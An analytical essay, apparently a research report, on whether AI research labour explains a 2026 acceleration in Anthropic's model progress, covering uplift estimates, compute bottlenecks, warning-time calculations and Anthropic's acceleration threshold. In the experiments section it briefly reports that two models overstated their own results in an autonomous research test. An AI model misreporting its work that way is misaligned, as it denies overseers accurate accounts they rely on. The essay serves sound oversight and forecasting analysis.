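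The pace may also have changed more than once. dprkay guesses that Anthropic was improving its models about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. If so, one straight line from October 2025 would average the slower and faster periods and understate the current rate. dprkay also says the pattern could be noise, given the large error bars.

### Mythos Preview's lead in hacking

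A model's lead can also be measured in months of earlier progress, without assuming a break date. Mythos Preview's 5.8-point lead equals about five months of progress at the earlier rate of 13.6 points a year.

Mythos Preview's lead was larger in one part of cybersecurity. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. It put this ability about seven months ahead of trend, but concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Because the AECI is an overall index, it averages over such differences, and someone who relied on it to prepare for AI-assisted attacks would have underestimated Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws by about two months.

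ExploitBench tests exploitation directly and shows roughly how large the gap is. Each model receives vulnerable versions of V8, a program that runs JavaScript, and the patches that fix them. It then tries to build attacks on 41 known flaws and can earn up to 16 points for the steps of a complete attack. With extra prompts to make full use of its budget, Opus 4.7 scored 3.7, Opus 4.8 scored 5.5 and Mythos Preview scored 9.9.

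Mythos Preview scored 2.7 times as high as Opus 4.7 on ExploitBench and led it by 4.2 points on the AECI. Much of the apparent contrast between these gaps comes from the units. Opus 4.8 covered about 30% of the distance between the two models on ExploitBench and 33% on the AECI, so the relative gaps between the three models were similar on both measures. The Mythos family also kept its lead over Opus in the next generation. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of the cyber evaluations it reported, including ExploitBench.

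## Whether AI's own research labour explains the latest acceleration

Anthropic's trend on the AECI steepened around October 2025. The cause matters more for forecasting than the exact slope. Extra compute raises the pace only while someone keeps paying for more of it, and the benefit of a one-off improvement in methods fades. But if better models speed up AI research, each advance helps bring about the next.

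### A feedback loop that the usual controls hide

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into three links. Higher capability gives a laboratory more AI research labour, more labour raises its total research effort, and more effort raises capability. With compute held fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if the three links together are strong enough.

When AI tools contribute to AI research, measuring progress against research effort can mislead. Suppose AI tools double what each researcher in a laboratory gets done. If research then goes twice as fast, progress per human researcher doubles, but progress per unit of total labour, human and artificial, stays the same. An analyst who controls for total labour will find no discontinuity, which is correct in the sense that a given amount of labour achieves no more than before. But the extra labour came from earlier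 progress in AI, so controlling for it removes the effect the analyst was looking for.

Measuring progress against human labour alone would still show the effect of AI's research labour, but would mix it with everything else that made researchers more productive. To separate AI's share, an analyst needs to know how much labour AI supplies and how much that labour speeds up research. Most of the disagreement is about these two numbers.

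### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Most of the METR staff who worked on its autumn assessment judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny reports that they also guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

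METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on training compute, headcount and AI use. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, one of the main rival explanations, did not cause the acceleration. The 80% figure is an informed judgement that outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

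The 80% applies to the pace in October 2026, not to the whole year before it. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. The AECI can keep rising in a straight line even when the cause of the rise changes in this way. The effect of a one-off improvement in methods in October 2025 would mostly have faded within a year, so something that kept growing probably sustained the pace. Candidates include AI labour and compute for experiments.

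*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, combines METR's two numbers into an estimate that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Taking 80% of a doubling on a log scale gives about the same figure (2^0.8 = 1.74). The same calculation gives 1.2 if the overall speed-up was 1.3-fold and 2.4 if it was threefold.

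The result surprised its authors. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026 at under 4%. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The surprise is a reason both to revise the forecasts and to suspect that METR's estimate is somewhat too high.

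### How Anthropic's own account changed

In April, Anthropic attributed the bend at Claude Mythos Preview to people. It interviewed the staff behind the advances it could identify, and they confirmed that AI models had given them no significant help. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as calling this its most direct evidence, and also the hardest to substantiate in public. Interviews are good evidence about who had a particular idea, but they are less good at detecting many small time savings, because a researcher who tests ten ideas in the time that three used to take may still correctly describe the successful one as a human discovery.

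Anthropic also argued that any AI help must have come from earlier, weaker models, so a bend caused by AI wouldn't be attributable to Mythos Preview itself. Greenblatt replies that this seems backward, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause an even larger one. The timing therefore offers little reassurance about what would happen next, though Greenblatt's reply doesn't show that AI caused the bend.

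Anthropic cited a staff survey in which respondents reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average. It estimated that a gain of that size made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity multiplier roughly ten times as large.

Anthropic became less certain over the summer. In its public risk report in August, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in a private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, according to Brinsa, but also found a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In late September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5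 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

A small difference around 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling, which the version in force since July measures against the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic wrote in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) interprets METR's evidence as showing that the company has already met it.

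### From staff productivity to research progress

Anthropic's claim that doubling the pace would take ten times more uplift is the most disputed part of its April case. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt starts from the same fourfold gain and reaches a very different answer. The calculation has two steps. First, progress in algorithms depends on labour L and on compute for experiments K:

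pace of algorithmic progress ∝ L^0.55 × K^0.45

The exponent 0.55 is the elasticity of progress with respect to labour, so 1% more labour raises the pace by about 0.55%. If staff work four times as fast and K stays the same, algorithmic progress is 4^0.55 ≈ 2.14 times as fast.

Second, only part of AI progress comes from better algorithms. Greenblatt estimates that part at two-thirds and attributes the rest to larger training runs, which don't get larger when researchers work faster. Overall progress is therefore about ⅔ × 2.14 + ⅓ = 1.76 times as fast, which Greenblatt rounds to 1.75. Doubling the overall pace would require algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times as fast, which would take a labour uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3. Anthropic's statement implies a figure of about 40.

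The elasticity could explain most of that gap. The table keeps Greenblatt's two-thirds and changes only the exponent on labour. The twelvefold column matches the uplift that, according to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally reported in the autumn.

| Elasticity to labour | Overall pace with fourfold uplift | Overall pace with twelvefold uplift | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
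| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 39 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's figure is consistent with an elasticity of about 0.25. Greenblatt considers 0.3, 0.55 and 0.7 all at least somewhat plausible, and the effects implied by that range alone run from a modest speed-up to one past the policy threshold. Nobody has measured the elasticity at an AI laboratory. The randomised experiments proposed by Ho and Whitfill would help to estimate it.

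The elasticity may also fall as labour grows. A team that works forty times faster with the same number of chips will spend most of its time waiting for results. Economists represent such a bottleneck with a different formula:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ (0.55 L^ρ + 0.45 K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is close to zero, this is almost the same as Greenblatt's formula. The more negative ρ is, the less extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. With ρ = −0.8, a fourfold uplift makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast, a twelvefold uplift 1.8 times and a fortyfold uplift 2.0 times. Both of Anthropic's statements from April fit this curve, and so does the AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.7 if the staff's twelvefold figure is roughly right. The fit is only a weak reason to take the bottleneck seriously, because the uplift figures are self-reported.

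Greenblatt thinks the first formula works better as an approximation for uplifts below about thirtyfold. METR's findings don't settle the matter. As Davidson argues, a doubling without faster growth in training compute counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. But it can't test the milder view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

These formulas give the immediate effect of an uplift, before faster research uses up the easier ideas. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace takes a labour uplift of 4 to 9 at first, but perhaps 10 after several months at the higher speed. The required uplift could rise much faster. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the rough earlier estimate that research effort and efficiency both triple every year, it would start at about 6, reach 14 after three months and pass 30 after six months. On those assumptions,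 a twelvefold uplift couldn't have kept the pace doubled for half a year on its own, so either AI's contribution became large only recently or another input was growing faster too.

### What the uplift surveys measure

The input to all of these calculations is as doubtful as the elasticity. Greenblatt distinguishes several possible meanings of "four times more productive". The formula requires serial acceleration, the factor by which a company would have to speed up all of its employees' work, including thinking and meetings, to make up for losing AI. Quadrupling the number of employees would help much less than quadrupling their speed, because people working in parallel have to coordinate. Even if a worker would need four times as long to do last week's tasks without AI, their productivity gain may be much less than fourfold, since some of those tasks weren't worth doing until AI made them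 quick.

Anthropic's survey was an informal Slack poll with 130 responses. Staff picked from fixed options, and the question's example of a 1.25-fold gain could have influenced their answers. Anthropic warned against expecting reliable figures from quick reactions. METR (2026) similarly criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its sample size and framing, and found that the survey provided little evidence about risk.

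Outside estimates were much lower than fourfold. Greenblatt's April guess was typical, at a 1.55-fold serial acceleration, which by the formula above makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineering is 1.6 times as fast and AI progress as a whole roughly 1.15 times as fast. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also thought researchers' gains were probably too small to cause a large acceleration. If these estimates were right and AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in the autumn, its contribution had more than tripled in about half a year.

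In a broader survey by METR (2026), estimates depended heavily on how the question was worded. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated their gains.

That earlier research, a randomised trial, found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced software developers down. More recent models speed developers up, according to METR (2026), but the size of the effect has become hard to measure. Some developers now refuse to take part, or leave out the tasks where they expect AI to help most, because they don't want to work without it. METR (2026) therefore considers its measured speed-up probably a lower bound. Surveys and trials seem to err in opposite directions, which leaves a wide range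 between their estimates.

Counts of code avoid self-reports but can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR (2026) calculated what the increase would imply if the code were as good and as concise as before. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, the researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83, which makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. If half of the new code is padding, the true increase is fourfold, researchers' output doubles and progress is 1.3 times as fast.

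### Compute for experiments as a rival cause

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but laboratories also use compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI gives a company a strong incentive to expand its compute for experiments. When AI makes experiments easier to write, the chips to run them become more valuable.

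If Anthropic increased experiment compute in proportion to labour, a much smaller labour uplift would be enough. In Greenblatt's formula, multiplying both inputs by 2.5 makes algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast, while getting the same speed-up from labour alone would take 5.3 times as much labour. Based on the formula's exponents, 55% of the speed-up is then due to labour and 45% to compute. AI labour's share would therefore be 55% of the 80% that METR attributed to AI, or 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half.

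Tadepalli infers the extra compute from incentives, so the argument depends on whether Anthropic could expand its experiments that quickly. Chips for experiments must come from training runs, customers or new purchases, and each source becomes harder to draw on as a laboratory takes more. Anthropic's figures for October 2025 to October 2026 would show how much its experiment compute grew.

Even then, the share to credit to AI would depend on the question. An estimate of what would happen if Anthropic lost its AI tools should include the extra compute in AI's share, since the company would have had less reason to buy it without them. If the question is what a legal limit on experiment compute would do, AI labour and compute should be counted separately. Tadepalli addresses this second question and concludes that the result favours such limits.

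### Experiments on AI-assisted and autonomous research

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment that measured uplift rather than asking people to estimate it. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives a model extra training, run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 ÷ 4.4).

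Comparing two models avoids having to find people willing to work without AI, but it measures only the gain from one generation of models to the next, four months apart, and not the total gain from AI. An increase of 1.8-fold every four months would compound to about 2.4-fold in six, not far from the threefold rise in staff reports, from fourfold in April to twelvefold in the autumn. But making a script faster is a task unusually favourable to AI, because a participant can measure every improvement immediately, which isn't possible when choosing a research question. If the whole 1.8-fold gain is treated as a serial acceleration of research, Greenblatt's formula gives an overall speed-up of only about 1.25.

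AI has done much worse when it had to supply the ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of compute for experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

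Newer models have similar weaknesses in ordinary research work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

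These failures don't contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic. METR also found that AI at Anthropic couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". A laboratory can speed up a great deal if people choose the ideas and AI builds and runs the experiments. But the failures suggest that this speedup has a limit, because once execution takes almost no time, the pace depends on human judgement and compute. For example, if execution took up half the time of a project, eliminating that time would only double the project's speed.

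### Evidence from other laboratories

If AI labour drives the acceleration at Anthropic, other companies with similar models should speed up as well. OpenAI's internal coding inference has grown 100-fold, which shows how heavily its staff use AI but doesn't measure how much faster their research goes.

In October, Google DeepMind reported a steady trend on its capability index and no significant end-to-end acceleration of its research. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

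The accounts may be compatible. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a growing share of the work needed just to keep the old pace. It would then be a major cause of progress without causing acceleration. More frequent releases are also consistent with a steady trend, because a company can divide the same yearly progress among more models. Something may also have changed between the two statements. DeepMind could distinguish these cases by publishing its compute for experiments and index scores for its models since October, dated by each model's first internal use.

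## How much warning each reading gives

The disputes over the size, date and cause of the speed-up affect how long people have to prepare for a dangerous capability. Suppose a regulator wants new safeguards in place before models reach a certain score. If progress has just become faster, then

warning time = (level of concern − current level) ÷ new slope − detection delay − reporting lag

The first term is the time from the break until models reach the level of concern. The detection delay is the time from the break until the data can show it. The reporting lag is the time between a laboratory's first use of a model and the publication of that model's scores.

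The reporting lag was 42 days for Claude Mythos Preview, but it can be much longer. METR's review of the risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July came out on 5 November, and at 29 points a year the AECI would have risen by about 9 points in that time. The lag shortens the warning by its full length if the danger begins inside the laboratory, for example when AI starts to automate research. It does not shorten the warning of misuse by customers, who get the model at about the same time as outsiders get its scores.

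### From slopes to months

If the level of concern is 30 AECI points above the current record, Anthropic's models would reach it in 1.9 years at their old pace of 15.5 points a year, in 1.0 years at 28.8 points a year, and in about five months at 67.4. Anthropic estimated the two faster rates in April using different break dates, so the choice of break date alone changes the estimated time by more than half a year.

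Nobody knows which score corresponds to a dangerous ability, and 30 points is only an illustration. An error of 5 points in that score changes the warning time by four months at the slowest pace but by less than one month at the fastest, so a regulator's exact choice of threshold matters less when progress is fast.

Time horizons give longer periods but a similar contrast. Eight doublings would raise the 50% horizon from 16 hours, the longest METR considers reliable with its older tasks, to 4,096 hours, or about two years of full-time work. They would take 56 months at seven months each, METR's first estimate, and 29 months at 3.6 months each, close to the pace among reasoning models in 2025.

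### How long a bend takes to show

A bend is invisible on the day it happens, because the new line starts where the old one ends. If the slope rises by Δ points a year, then after t years the typical model is Δ × t points above the old trend. An analyst who treats a score as unusual once it is two standard deviations above that trend will notice the bend when Δ × t = 2σ, so

detection delay = 2σ ÷ Δ

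where σ is the noise in a single score. With noise of 1.5 points and a change in slope of 28.8 − 15.5 = 13.3 points a year, the delay is 3 ÷ 13.3 = 0.23 years, or about 2.7 months. The noise figure is an assumption, but a modest one, since changing the set of benchmarks moved Mythos Preview's score by two or three points.

| Slope after the break | Time to gain 30 points | Detection delay | Reporting lag | Warning time |
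|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 (no break) | 23 months | None | 1.4 months | 22 months |
| 28.8 | 12.5 months | 2.7 months | 1.4 months | 8 months |
| 67.4 | 5.3 months | 0.7 months | 1.4 months | 3 months |

Nearly doubling the slope therefore cuts the warning time by more than 60%, because the delays take up a larger share of a shorter period.

The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the analyst knows the old trend exactly and that a new model comes out on the day the gap reaches 3 points. Even then, noise will put about half of such models below the alarm level. If Anthropic's trend bent at the start of October 2025, as METR's main analysis assumes, then according to the formula the bend should have been visible by late December. But Claude Opus 4.6 was still close to the old trend line in February 2026, the first clear departure came in April, and METR published its estimate 13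 months after the assumed break. The bend in the public ECI took longer to establish. Epoch AI's first analysis used data up to December 2025, 20 months after the break date it found, though an analyst who reran the test every month might have noticed the change sooner.

Time horizons have become too noisy for quick detection. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which corresponds to noise of roughly 0.9 doublings. Speeding up from one doubling every seven months to one every 3.6 months adds about 1.6 doublings a year, so the formula gives a delay of about 14 months, half of the 29 months available. Some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects every model alike, which would make the true delay shorter. But longer tasks with reliable human timings would clearly give more warning.

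### Why a jump is hard to interpret

A jump can trigger an alarm immediately because it doesn't build up over time. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend on the day of its announcement, almost twice the 3 points needed for an alarm. But a lucky set of benchmarks, a one-off jump and the start of a steeper trend would each have produced a score like that.

Later comparable models return to the old line after a fluke, keep a constant lead over it after a jump, and extend that lead after a bend. To tell a bend from a jump, an analyst has to compare the leads of two models. Each score has 1.5 points of noise, so the difference between them has 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points. The lead must therefore grow by about twice that, or 4.2 points, which takes another 3.8 months at 13.3 points a year. After subtracting those months, the first 2.7 months and the reporting lag, fewer than five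 of the original 12.5 months of warning remain.

Guessing wrong in the meantime can put a forecast off by about nine months. After a jump of 5.8 points, a level that was 30 points away arrives about four and a half months sooner, and the remaining 24.2 points still take 19 months at the old pace. If the slope had also risen to 28.8 points a year, they would take 10 months. Anyone planning around Mythos Preview in April had to allow for both dates. People who could see only public scores had to wait for METR's chart of unreleased models in November.

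### False alarms and missed breaks

An analyst can raise alarms earlier by responding to smaller departures from the trend, but noise will then cause more false alarms. The table assumes seven new models a year with independent, normally distributed errors of 1.5 points, and a bend of 13.3 points a year.

| Points above the old trend needed for an alarm | Detection delay | Chance of a false alarm in a year without a break |
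|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.4 months | 70% |
| 3.0 | 2.7 months | 15% |
| 4.5 | 4.1 months | 1% |

For a bend of this size, the strictest rule detects the change only six weeks later than the middle one, but the delay is much longer for smaller bends. If the slope rises by a factor of 1.3, the low figure that METR said would not surprise it, models take 18 months to gain 30 points. The middle rule detects the change after about 8 months and leaves almost 9 months of warning, while the strictest rule takes almost 12 months and leaves 5.

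The middle rule gives about as much warning of this mild speed-up as of a near-doubling. With a milder speed-up, progress takes longer to reach the level of concern, but the speed-up also takes longer to distinguish from noise, and the two effects nearly cancel. A speed-up too small to detect can therefore still be harmful.

The right rule depends on what response an alarm triggers. For example, an alarm from Ho and colleagues' detector raised a 10% chance of a real acceleration to at most 23%. At 23%, acting on the alarm is worthwhile if missing a real break would do more than about 3.3 times (77 ÷ 23) as much harm as responding to a false alarm. Asking a laboratory for more data easily meets that condition. Halting a training run might not, so a regulator could reserve it for a second, stricter alarm.

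### What to watch under each view

If the bend is a lasting change in the pace of progress, the capability series themselves are the natural indicators. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of its four measures, and an analyst could wait until at least two of those three depart from their trends at the same time before raising an alarm. This would prevent false alarms caused by a quirk of one measure, but not those caused by an unusual model that all of them include. According to Brinsa, METR plotted unreleased models by the date most Anthropic employees could use them. A public series that did the same would remove much of the reporting lag.

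On the compute view, chips and spending should give earlier warning than scores, because a lab has to pay for computing capacity before it can train a model. Revenue is one source of that money. According to figures Todd collected, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

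Much of that apparent acceleration comes from the changing mix of companies. Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. If Anthropic has a tenth of their combined revenue, the total grows about 4.2-fold a year. If it has half, the total grows 6.8-fold, although neither company has sped up. Anyone tracking spending should therefore look at each company separately. On this view, the most useful figure would be the share of compute used for reinforcement learning, since progress should slow once that share stops rising, but laboratories don't publish it.

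People who distrust the scale need new measures before they can put a date on anything. Anthropic ran into this measurement problem with Mythos Preview in April, before Kinniment and colleagues described it in November. The company used a set of automated research tasks to rule out dangerous ability, because a model that failed them probably couldn't speed up research much. Mythos Preview passed the thresholds for top human performance on all of them, so the tasks no longer gave Anthropic evidence that a model was far from the level of concern. Such a test gives only one warning, when models start to pass it.

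Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. In one of Anthropic's tasks, a model has to make a program for a graphics processor run faster. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equal to eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold with the standard supporting software, which is below the eight-hour mark, and 427-fold with an experimental version, which is well above the 40-hour mark. A laboratory that used only the standard software would have missed any warning the test could give.

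If AI labour drives progress, the earliest signs should appear in the daily work of research staff, months before the resulting models. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. A laboratory could track the time from an idea to its first result, or the number of experiments per researcher. It would have to treat individual success stories with care. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic's staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. The company followed up and found that each was real, but smaller than or different from what people had first thought.

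On the AI-labour view, a constant slope is also the wrong assumption. A gain of 30 points takes 12.5 months at a steady 28.8 points a year. If progress starts at that pace and the pace doubles every year, the same gain takes 9.4 months, or 7.7 months if the pace doubles every six months. A gain of 100 points takes three and a half years at the steady pace but 21 months if the pace doubles yearly. A straight line is therefore a tolerable approximation over short periods, even for someone who expects strong feedback, but it could be badly wrong over several years.

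### How forecasters revised their dates

Forecasts in the spring depended heavily on how people interpreted Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* entered different doubling times for the time horizon into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. The model put the first AI able to automate all AI research around February 2027 with a doubling time of one month, and around August 2027 with a doubling time of two. The essay gave roughly even odds that such a system would arrive before 2028, barring regulation or other obstacles.

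METR's November assessment of Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to bring forward its own forecast for the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the team's most bullish member, gave this a 50% chance before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expected it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress by a lot. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

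They reached these dates by several methods:

| What the method extends or matches | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
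| The AI Futures Project's full model, matched to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The warning ranges from about three months to about 19, measured from the day of publication. The shortest estimate deserves the most caution because it comes from the model that had not predicted a speed-up of this size, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish why. When they also required the model to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, its predicted dates moved later. The other methods mostly leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. They also share some data, so their rough agreement on late 2027 is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent sources would be.

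Others drew similar conclusions from the same material. According to Mowshowitz, Todd extended Anthropic's automation data and found that its models could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Cotra went further, arguing that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz hardly changed his position because he had already revised it heavily before METR published anything.

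Davidson accepted the shorter timelines but not everything the AI Futures Project concluded from them. Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating up to superintelligence. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson still takes a compute bottleneck seriously and thinks the question could go either way. For warning time, this means the date of automated research has become less uncertain than the time between that date and much more capable systems.

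### A threshold based on the pace of progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a capability threshold that the company's pace of progress can trigger, whereas most such thresholds depend on a particular model. Anthropic reaches it if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company's pace of progress doubles, plausibly in substantial part because of automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that in the second case, the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

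The aim is to catch a feedback loop early, but a new model's effect on research appears only in the scores of its successors. Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty in April, noting that the measurement is backward-looking while the threshold is forward-looking.

The amount of warning depends on how the company measures the pace of progress. Suppose the slope suddenly doubles and Anthropic compares the last 12 months of progress with an ordinary year. After six months the ratio is 1.5, because half of the window still lies before the change, and it reaches 2 only after a full year. If the level of concern was 30 points away when the slope doubled, and the new slope is 28.8 points a year, models reach that level about two weeks after the ratio reaches 2. With a reporting lag of 42 days, outsiders would learn of the doubling after models had already reached the level of concern. Fitting a line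 to the scores since the suspected break shortens the delay but produces more false alarms.

The other route, full replacement of research staff, could come later still. METR objected in May that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. In April, Anthropic had called it unlikely that Mythos Preview could dramatically speed up the company's progress through narrow abilities alone. The autumn evidence favours METR's objection, because Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed while its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was still not close to replacing its researchers.

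The policy allows the delay to be avoided, because the second condition applies when Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling. The company used this provision on 10 November, when it stated in an amendment to its share sale filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on current models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, it had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the statements can both be true, since the card covers a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

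Earlier versions of the filing show how easily a break can go unnoticed, even with complete internal data. In the first, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might identify a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later, the company added that this had already occurred. Specialists also disagreed about events months old. Although METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

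A threshold that rests on forecasts gives more warning, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's report, and the filing doesn't give the size or date of the acceleration the company expects. A company could therefore put off an unwelcome finding by forecasting less acceleration. It could answer much of this objection by giving dated forecasts to an outside evaluator and letting the evaluator publish them once the models are out. Comparing even a few of these forecasts with the results would show whether the company tends to underestimate acceleration.

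Warning time is useful only if it is longer than the time needed to respond. At the threshold, Anthropic's policy calls for recording critical development work and using AI to look for security threats and for concerning behaviour by people or AI systems. The company also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are safe. Some of this would be hard to complete in the eight months shown in the middle row of the first table. More time would have to come from slower progress. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that on 12 September, while METR was still examining the company's data, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. But the policy separates the company's own plans from its more demanding recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says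 it cannot commit to following unilaterally.
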